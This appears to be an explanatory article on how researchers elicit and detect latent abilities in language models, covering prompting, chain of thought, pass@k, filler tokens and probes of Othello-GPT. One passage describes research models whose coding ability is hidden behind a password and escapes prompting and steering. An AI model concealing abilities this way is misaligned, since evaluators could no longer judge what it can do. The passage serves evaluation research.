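# Latent capabilities in trained AI models: how researchers find them and tell them from newly learned ones

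## What a latent capability is and what would show that a model has one

A latent capability is an ability that a trained AI model's weights already support but that ordinary use of the model does not show. The idea matters most for language models, because developers train them on very broad text and nobody knows in advance everything they will be able to do. Researchers have to find out afterwards through elicitation, which means any method that brings out an ability the model already has. Capability creation is a change that lets a model do what it could not do before with any practical amount of effort. The two can look the same from the outside, since in both cases a model that used to fail now succeeds.

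A small example involves no training. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put this question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times with no other instructions, and the model recommended walking every time. Jo then told the model to act as an expert adviser and to write out the situation and the task before recommending anything, and it got 17 of 20 right. With the adviser role alone it got 0 of 20, so the improvement came from writing out the situation and the task.

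The weights were the same throughout, and the added instructions contained no facts about cars. Another version of the prompt did supply the facts (the car's model, the driveway where it stood) without asking for the task, and it scored only 6 of 20. This was a pilot study by one author with one model and one question, too small to support a general rule about prompts, but it does show that a model can score zero on a question despite having the relevant knowledge.

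### Weights, prompts and training

A language model is a mathematical function defined by numbers called weights, often billions of them. The weights change during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws a token from them, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. To get from the input to the scores, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which vary with the input.

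Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a large body of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When a program checks the answers and rewards the correct ones, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the model's weights. The weights stay the same when people change the prompt, which is the text the model reads, or add a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

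The boundary between a model and its surroundings is partly a choice. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify the model with the function and its weights, and treat the prompt and token sampling as background conditions. They compare this to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The lighting in the room affects how well he does, but it isn't part of his skill. They grant that this boundary is largely a convention, and that a complex enough scaffold amounts to a new model.

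### Three events that share the name "discovery"

Researchers may find an ability that was already in the weights, as with the car wash, in which case only their knowledge of the model changes. A system may also acquire an ability through its own training or exploration, as when a program gets better at a game by playing against itself. Its weights change, and earlier versions lacked the skill. Finally, a system may use an ability it already has to discover a new result, such as a proof nobody had found. That ability may be much older than the proof, and the proof alone does not show how the model acquired it.

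*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) uses one model to study a second model's performance on families of tasks and write up its strengths and limits. Although a model does the investigating, the abilities it finds are already in the second model's weights.

Whether an ability was latent or newly learned matters in practice. Every copy of a model's weights has its latent abilities, including copies that people downloaded long ago. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that researchers have brought out latent capabilities long after a model's first release. If further training created the ability, older copies lack it until someone repeats that training.

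### Can do and tends to do

A model may also fail at something it can do because it tends to do something else. In 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 answered only 27% of test questions that depended on a single out-of-place sentence in a long document. The news site The Decoder reported that accuracy rose to 98% when Anthropic began the model's reply with a few words saying that the most relevant sentence in the context would follow. The model could evidently find the sentence but tended to decline to answer from it.

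The word for such a tendency is propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form, starting from a standard model of exam results:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b is the difficulty of the item, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. At θ = b the chance is one half, and more ability always raises it. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so their formula multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling:

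P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Success is likely only when θ is between the lower limit b_l and the upper limit b_u. For example, a system that likes red might have to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference is. The system's ability to compare sums of money is the same in both cases. If b_u goes to infinity, so that a high θ never hurts performance, the formula reduces to the ordinary one for capabilities.

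Safety researchers have used this distinction for some years. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other institutions, separates tests of dangerous capabilities from tests of a model's propensity to use them for harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction and adds that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A model that never does something in testing may be unable to do it, or may be able to but have a low propensity to do it.

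### Three senses of "already there"

If a model fails an ordinary test but does well after some intervention, the claim that it already had the ability can mean at least three things.

It can mean that the right behaviour appears within a practical number of samples: ask often enough and the model produces it unaided.

Calling a capability latent can mean that very little added information brings the behaviour out. *Bits That Count*, a paper at the ICML conference in 2026, found that if a model already has an ability, a few bits of information in a single training example can unlock a large share of its maximum performance. Teaching the ability to a model that lacks it takes orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level. The paper measures this information with excess description length (EDL), which is how much generally useful information, in bits, a model absorbs from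 its training examples.

Having a latent capability can also mean that the relevant information is readable from the model's activations, whatever the model outputs. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier they train to read a given property from the activations. Harding and Sharadin also accept this kind of evidence, since they allow the criterion for success to concern a model's internal states as well as its output.

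A model can have a capability in one of these senses but not in another. An ability requires that the relevant information be readable from the model's activations, but this is not sufficient, because the model may never use that information. In a trivial sense, activations always carry unused information. Once a model has read "23 + 34", its activations contain both numbers, and a powerful enough classifier could do the addition itself, even if the model can't.

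Sampling and training can also give different results. Hofstätter and colleagues built models with abilities hidden behind a password. For one hidden coding ability, prompting and steering (altering the activations while the model runs) both failed to bring it out, and only fine-tuning worked. This result fits poorly with the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), which counts a capability as latent if steering or prompting can elicit it and as absent if it takes explicit training. Because a password is a kind of prompt, that definition makes the coding ability latent for anyone who knew the password and, for practical purposes, absent for everyone else, even though the model's weights were the same.

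### Counting attempts: pass@k

The standard measure for the sampling sense is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that usually fails on a single attempt can therefore be likely to succeed at least once in many. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 100 attempts and about 92% in 256.

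In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain nothing but failures. With 200 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 100, the fraction is (100 × 99)/(200 × 199), about 0.25, and the estimate is 75%.

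Putting the observed rate of 2 in 200 into the simpler formula gives 63% instead. Averaged over many batches, the simpler formula gives too low a result, while the estimator gives the correct one. A model with a true success rate of 1% will have no successes in some batches of 200 and four or five in others. Because the curve flattens as p grows, batches with more successes than expected raise the simpler formula's average by less than batches with fewer lower it.

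Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on program code, on 164 hand-written programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. On one problem, a single sample had a 0.5% chance of passing.

The 92% in the worked example holds for one problem with a 1% success rate. A model that averages 1% over a benchmark because it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest will still score 1% at k = 256. pass@k also depends on having a way to recognise the correct answer, and a user without one misses much of the gain from repeated sampling. A version of Codex with further fine-tuning solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With a hundred samples, it solved 77.5% when the problems' own tests picked the answer, but only 44.5% when the answer with the highest average probability under the model was chosen.

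### Why failure under one prompt does not show absence

Twenty failures in a row can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail all twenty attempts about 82% of the time. More importantly, all twenty attempts use the same prompt, so they don't show whether the model would succeed with a different one.

A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) traced a low mathematics score for the model Qwen3-8B partly to the wording of the answer instructions: 43.8% of its outputs just repeated the prompt's template. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) expresses the general problem as an equation, in which an observed score is the sum of the underlying ability, random noise, and shifts caused by the phrasing, by settings such as temperature, and by the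 surrounding context. Noise averages out over many questions, but a fixed format shifts the results in the same direction on every question, so adding more questions in that format doesn't remove the shift. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that doesn't explain how the capability was elicited is really a claim about a testing configuration.

Many results, however, barely depend on the prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models scored 97–99% on the American law-school admission test with no prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained format. Rewording also doesn't fix every failure. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) put the car wash question to seven models in six phrasings, and six of the models preferred "walk" in all of them. But that experiment tested only one kind of elicitation. It compared the probabilities of the two words immediately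 after the question, so the models couldn't write anything out first, which had helped in Jo's trials.

Adding text to a prompt can also make good elicitation fail. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 100 correct answers out of 100 when prompted with only the situation-and-task instruction. When the same instruction was inside longer prompts of the kind a commercial product uses, the model's accuracy was between 0 and 30%.

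### Why a nonzero probability is too weak a test

Although no single failure proves that a model lacks a capability, crediting it with anything it has some chance of producing would credit it with nearly everything. The step that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so the model has some chance of producing almost any text, including correct proofs of hard theorems.

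A nonzero chance of producing the right answer is not enough to show that a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random from the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 20-token answer is 1 in 10^100, and no one would say that UNIFORM can answer the question. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can practically produce on a finite budget, which they call its accessible support. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, one below which success is a statistical impossibility and a higher one above which the model counts as capable. Because someone has to choose the thresholds, a claim that a model has an ability in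 the sampling sense is incomplete unless it gives a number of attempts.

A high success rate can also mislead. Blind guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question hits the right answer at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. A model told to output 57 whatever comes next will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition. Harding and Sharadin suggest varying the question. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing "plus" with "the sum of" should not. On their account, a model has an ability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at that task.

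The car wash example shows how demanding this is. Distance should not affect the answer, because the car has to be at the car wash however near it is. One of the seven models in *The Model Says Walk*, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred "drive" in all six phrasings, a perfect score by a simple count. But when the experiment varied the distance, the model's preference changed along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance does matter.

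## Step-by-step arithmetic: an ability found by changing the prompt

Writing the problem out before answering, which fixed most of the car wash answers, comes from a method researchers developed on school arithmetic. That method grew out of work with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI presented in 2020. At the time, developers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of examples to get it to do a particular task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, instead put solved examples into GPT-3's prompt, added an unsolved one, and had the model continue the text. This is called few-shot prompting. A zero-shot prompt has only the question or an instruction.

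On some tasks, examples in the prompt made a large difference. GPT-3 solved 4.0% of four-digit additions with no examples, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with a longer list. When stray punctuation separated the letters of a word, it recovered the word 8% of the time with no examples and 67% of the time with 100. It recovered words spelled backwards less than 1% of the time, with or without examples.

Brown and colleagues left open whether, in general, the model learned these tasks from the prompt or the examples only showed which of its existing skills to use. In either case, the model retains nothing from the prompt once it is removed. The researchers found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training data, and many of the wrong answers looked like a forgotten carry, so memorised answers can't explain much of the arithmetic. For the word puzzles, they leaned towards learning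 from the prompt, because such puzzles are unlikely to occur in ordinary text.

### Showing the working

Word problems that take several steps remained hard for language models, even with solved examples in the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working to these examples in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the solved example gave only a question and its answer, the model answered 27. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. These written steps are called a chain of thought.

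Wei and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The models were Google's PaLM and LaMDA, OpenAI's Codex, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Weights | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
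| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |

The previous record was 55%, set by a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on such problems and combined with a verifier that checked its answers. PaLM exceeded that with eight examples in its prompt. In a set of 50 correct answers from LaMDA, all but one or two had valid reasoning.

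Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and used a second prompt to get the final number. On MultiArith, a set of word problems that need several operations, the instruction-following GPT-3's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%, and that of the largest PaLM model rose from 12.5% to 43.0%. When GPT-3 was instead given eight example problems with answers but no working, it reached only 33.8% on MultiArith.

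They also tried fifteen other openings on MultiArith. "First," scored 77.3% and "Let's think" 57.5%, but "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%. The openings that helped were the ones that encouraged the model to write out its reasoning. The 17.7% baseline is low partly because the ordinary zero-shot prompt ended in a phrase like "The answer is", which led GPT-3 to give a number without writing out any reasoning first.

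### Revealed skill or extra computation

"Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, so it can't have taught the model to add or multiply, but it does change how much the model computes before answering. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass the activations for each token through a fixed stack of layers, called a forward pass. GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers for 2 + 2 as for a word problem with ten steps. A model that answers immediately has to finish its calculation within those layers. If it writes intermediate steps, each new token becomes input to the next forward pass, so the first layer can use results that the last layer produced.

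Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing intermediate tokens adds to what a transformer can compute. Earlier proofs had shown that transformers without intermediate tokens can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of constant depth can solve. If TC⁰ is as small as complexity theorists think, it leaves out some problems that sound simple, such as tracking the order of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. A model that can write intermediate tokens can easily do this by noting the new order after each swap.

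Let n be the length of the input, t(n) the number of intermediate tokens, and CoT(t(n)) the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps, and SPACE(s) is the set it can solve with about s cells of memory. The left half means that a transformer, given some mild changes to the standard architecture, can carry out t steps of any such program by writing t tokens. The paper also proves that a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly t(n)² + n² steps. The transformer gains little if t(n) grows only like log n, but it can follow the cups if t(n) grows in proportion to n. If t(n) can be any polynomial in n, transformers solve exactly the problems in P,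 the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Transformers that write no intermediate tokens are still limited, and according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put them inside TC⁰.

These theorems are about what some choice of weights could do on inputs of unlimited length. They don't show that training finds such weights, and a four-step word problem may be short enough to solve in one forward pass.

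For word problems, a breakdown by number of operations is more direct evidence. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 got 90.9% of one-operation problems right when it answered immediately, but only 33.8% of MultiArith, whose problems need several operations. With worked examples in the prompt, it got 91.7% of MultiArith right, while its score on one-operation problems fell slightly, to 88.8%. So the model could already do single operations but couldn't reliably combine them without writing out the steps, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

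Whether the combined ability counts as latent depends on what one includes in the model. On Harding and Sharadin's view, the weights supported multi-step arithmetic all along, but someone who considers only what a single forward pass can do would disagree.

### Dots in place of steps

To test whether extra forward passes alone were enough, Wei and colleagues had LaMDA write a row of dots, as long as the equation it needed, before answering. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote out reasoning steps. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%, which is evidence against the idea that worked examples help only by activating relevant knowledge.

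Dots are a weaker aid than written steps even in theory, because a dot is the same whatever the model has computed and so can't carry a result forward as a written "3" can. Extra dots let a transformer calculate more in parallel without making the calculation deeper, so it stays within TC⁰, though it can probably solve more of the problems in that class.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model can learn to use this room. Their main task, 3SUM, gives a list of short digit strings and asks whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every column. For instance, 14, 27 and 79 qualify because their columns add up to 10 and 20. They trained a small four-layer transformer from scratch. On lists of twelve strings, it reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer and 66%, close to chance, without them. The dots make an efficient method possible,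 in which each dot holds the sum of one pair and the next layer looks for a third string that completes it.

But the model needed special training to use the dots, in which half of the sequences had the pair sums written out in their place. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, with slightly longer lists, it stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Training on written reasoning in which later steps depend on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning, didn't help it use dots either. The researchers concluded that the language models of the day were unlikely to benefit from them.

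More recent models do benefit from filler tokens, without being trained to use them. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% if a string of counting numbers came before the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two open-weight models on small systems of equations, where DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller on questions like the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, where DeepSeek V3 rose from 21% to 24%.

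To test whether the model uses the dots for computation or the filler just works as a lucky prompt, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored activations at the dot positions from one problem into another. In a task with one fact and one addition, this made the model give the first problem's answer 13% of the time, and it generally moved that answer sharply up the ranking. They also found that when DeepSeek V3 writes out its reasoning, each intermediate value appears in the activations just before the model writes it. With dots, the activations look more like the usual single-pass calculation spread over more positions. Some of the benefit of written steps in recent models may therefore come from the extra positions, but for LaMDA in 2022 the benefit came from the content of the steps.

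### What the prompt contributes

If a model already has some tendency to write out solutions, it should sometimes do so without any special prompt. Wang and Zhou (2024) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*. They started an answer from each of the ten most likely first tokens, then continued each one in the usual way, by taking the most likely token at every step. Some of the continuations were step-by-step solutions, and in those the model tended to give its final answer a much higher probability than the runner-up. Wang and Zhou used that gap to choose among the ten, and the accuracy of Mistral-7B on GSM8K rose from 9.9% to 25.1%. This is good evidence for a latent ability in the sampling sense, because the model produced the solutions within ten tries.

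Few-shot examples also seem to specify a task more than they teach it, at least when the task is familiar. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models examples with randomly chosen labels, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy on classification and multiple-choice questions usually fell only a little. The examples still helped because they showed the format, the possible answers and the kind of text to expect.

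Kojima and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave GPT-3 worked examples of multiple-choice commonsense questions before testing it on mathematics. On algebra problems that were also multiple-choice, these examples produced 57% of the improvement that matching examples did. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, they produced only 13%. GPT-3's results on the punctuation puzzles are harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a new rule from the hundred examples, or the examples may just have clarified the instruction.

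A program can also search for good prompts. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which has a language model propose instructions, scores each on sample problems and keeps the best. It found a longer variant of Kojima's phrase, ending "to be sure we have the right answer", that raised GPT-3's score on MultiArith from 78.7% to 82.0%. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method, OPRO, which shows the model its earlier prompts with their scores and asks for better ones. With OPRO's best-known prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", Google's PaLM 2-L scored 80.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.8% with Kojima's phrase and 34.0% with no added instruction.

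Both searches produced rewordings of a request for steps, with much smaller gains than the original phrase had produced. The models also can't have learned much mathematics from the searches, because choosing one phrase out of a thousand conveys at most ten bits of information about the problems used for scoring.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On GSM8K, worked examples slightly lowered the smallest PaLM model's score and more than tripled the largest model's. Wei and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning an emergent ability of scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), also led by Wei, collects many more cases and calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

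Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently, its score is p¹⁰. As p improves from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99, the score rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the suddenness disappeared. A small model that scores near zero may therefore already have much of the ability. The jump still matters to users, who need the whole answer to be right.

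In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on a task began to score above chance at a smaller size than models given few-shot prompts. With more training examples, that size was smaller still. By extrapolating this trend back to no fine-tuning, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would show the ability from a prompt.

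According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model size at which chain of thought starts to work has also been falling, partly because developers now fine-tune models for it. PaLM with 8 billion weights scored 4.1% on GSM8K when prompted with worked examples. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model of the same size, scores 81.4% when prompted only with "Let's think step by step", so the threshold doesn't depend on size alone.

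### Models that reason by default

Many newer models write out their steps without being asked, because developers train them on worked solutions or with reinforcement learning. Their multi-step arithmetic is no longer latent, since it appears in ordinary use, and the old prompts help less. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this on GSM8K in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They tested three models from 2024: Mathstral, which specializes in mathematics; Qwen2.5, a general model that is strong in mathematics; and Llama-3.1, which has no particular training for reasoning.

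| Model | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | Eight human-written worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 79.3% |

The phrase still adds 14 points for Llama but only about 2 for the other two models, whose scores drop with worked examples. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a model by making it copy an unfamiliar style. The scoring method can affect results even more than style does. With one worked example and no instructions about format, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when the software looked for the answer in the benchmark's own notation, and 86.9% when a further prompt asked for the final number. Developers often report results with worked examples, so their figures can understate what a model can do.

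*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for step-by-step thinking brought only marginal gains in models trained specifically to reason at length, and made responses take 20–80% longer. Other models improved modestly on average, but their answers varied more.

The benefit also depends a lot on the task. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which covers over 100 papers and new tests of 14 models, found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, written reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or response contained an equals sign. Written reasoning can also make performance worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* tested models on tasks where people do worse when they think in words, and on one of them OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3% below GPT-4o answering directly.

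Asking a model to reason still produces large gains in some cases. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, a prompt that asked for reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level of the test, while Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 15.6 points at the same level. At another level, most of the open-weight models did worse with the reasoning prompt, partly because of formatting. The test required answers in JSON, a strict data format, and the prompt reduced Mistral-7B's share of valid JSON answers from 70.4% to 7.3%.

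## The board position inside a model trained to predict game moves

A probe reads a property directly from a model's activations, whereas prompting and repeated sampling only show what the model puts in its output. To build a probe, researchers run the model on many inputs, record its activations at a chosen layer, and label each recording with the property they want to read, such as whether a certain square on a game board is empty. Without changing the model's weights, they then train a small classifier to predict the labels from some of the recordings and test it on the rest.

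The simplest kind is the linear probe:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of activations and W is a table of numbers, which researchers adjust when they train the probe. Each row of W belongs to one possible answer and gives that answer a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by computing e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ). A nonlinear probe has an extra layer in between:

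p(x) = softmax(W₁ · max(0, W₂x))

This lets it combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't.

### A network that saw only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows directly which squares are occupied, but working out the colours requires following every flip.

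In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on such lists. It has eight layers and 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc (the four central squares start out occupied). Its input did not indicate that the squares form a grid or that discs change colour. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000 championship games.

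On new games, the version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the 0.01% rate, because it rose to only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the error rates at the best layer for each probe:

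| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important comparison because even random weights pass on some information about the moves. Training the network on random games reduced the nonlinear probes' error from 25.4% to 1.7%, so most of what they could read came from training. The linear probes improved much less, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

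### Editing the board

A readable board could still be a by-product that has no effect on the network's predictions. To test this, Li and colleagues used a causal intervention, which means changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on its output. They gave the network a partial game and chose one disc to flip, for example a white disc on E6. Starting at a middle layer, they adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe read E6 as black. Each adjustment follows the rule

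x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where B′ is the edited board, L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. This is the method that normally trains a network's weights, except that here the weights stay fixed and the activations change. The next layer also draws on unedited activations from earlier moves, which can partly restore the old board, so the researchers repeated the edit at each later layer.

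Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most likely moves and counted the illegal ones among them plus the legal ones missing. Across 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board to predict moves, since those positions can't have appeared in its training games.

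### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had done badly because of how the researchers labelled the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, so a black disc changes its label every turn. A linear probe on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% when the labels were black, white and empty.

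Algebra shows why the labels matter. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. A linear probe can read m or t, but no weighted sum of the two gives their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, and Li and colleagues' probes were probably computing it themselves. The network has little use for absolute colours because the rules are the same for both players.

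The linear probe also made editing simpler, because Nanda and colleagues only had to add a fixed vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Another linear probe identified the discs that the latest move had flipped, and subtracting its vector reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

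*MetaOthello* (2026) extended the result to models trained on mixtures of Othello variants with different rules. Linear probes could still read "mine", "yours" and "empty" for every variant, though less accurately than in models trained on a single game.

### Did the probe work out the board itself?

The main objection to Li and colleagues' probes, raised in *Agentic Large Language Models*, is that a nonlinear probe may itself have computed the board from the moves. A powerful enough classifier could likewise add two numbers that a model has only read. The same kind of probe still got a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network, which partly answers the objection. But training might also have put the moves into a form that is easier for a probe to use.

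Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appears, and trained the same probes on those. This is a control task. Since no rule connects the random tags to the words, a probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

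- For a linear probe, 97.2% − 71.2% = 26.0 points.
- For a nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units, 97.3% − 92.8% = 4.5 points.

The two probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the nonlinear probe could have done nearly as well by memorising. With only 10 hidden units, it was still 97.2% accurate, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

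A weakness of control tasks, though, is that the score depends partly on the model as well as the probe, because memorising a tag for each word is easier when the activations clearly identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite.

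Another answer is to measure how much a probe has to learn to reach its accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat this as a problem of sending messages. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch, because a label that the probe considers likely takes few bits to send. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If there are K possible labels and the batches end at positions t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the total number of bits is

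L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the probe they trained on the first tᵢ labels, and i runs from 1 to S − 1. The total is small if a few examples are enough for the probe to predict the rest. Excess description length counts bits in a similar way, but for a model's own training.

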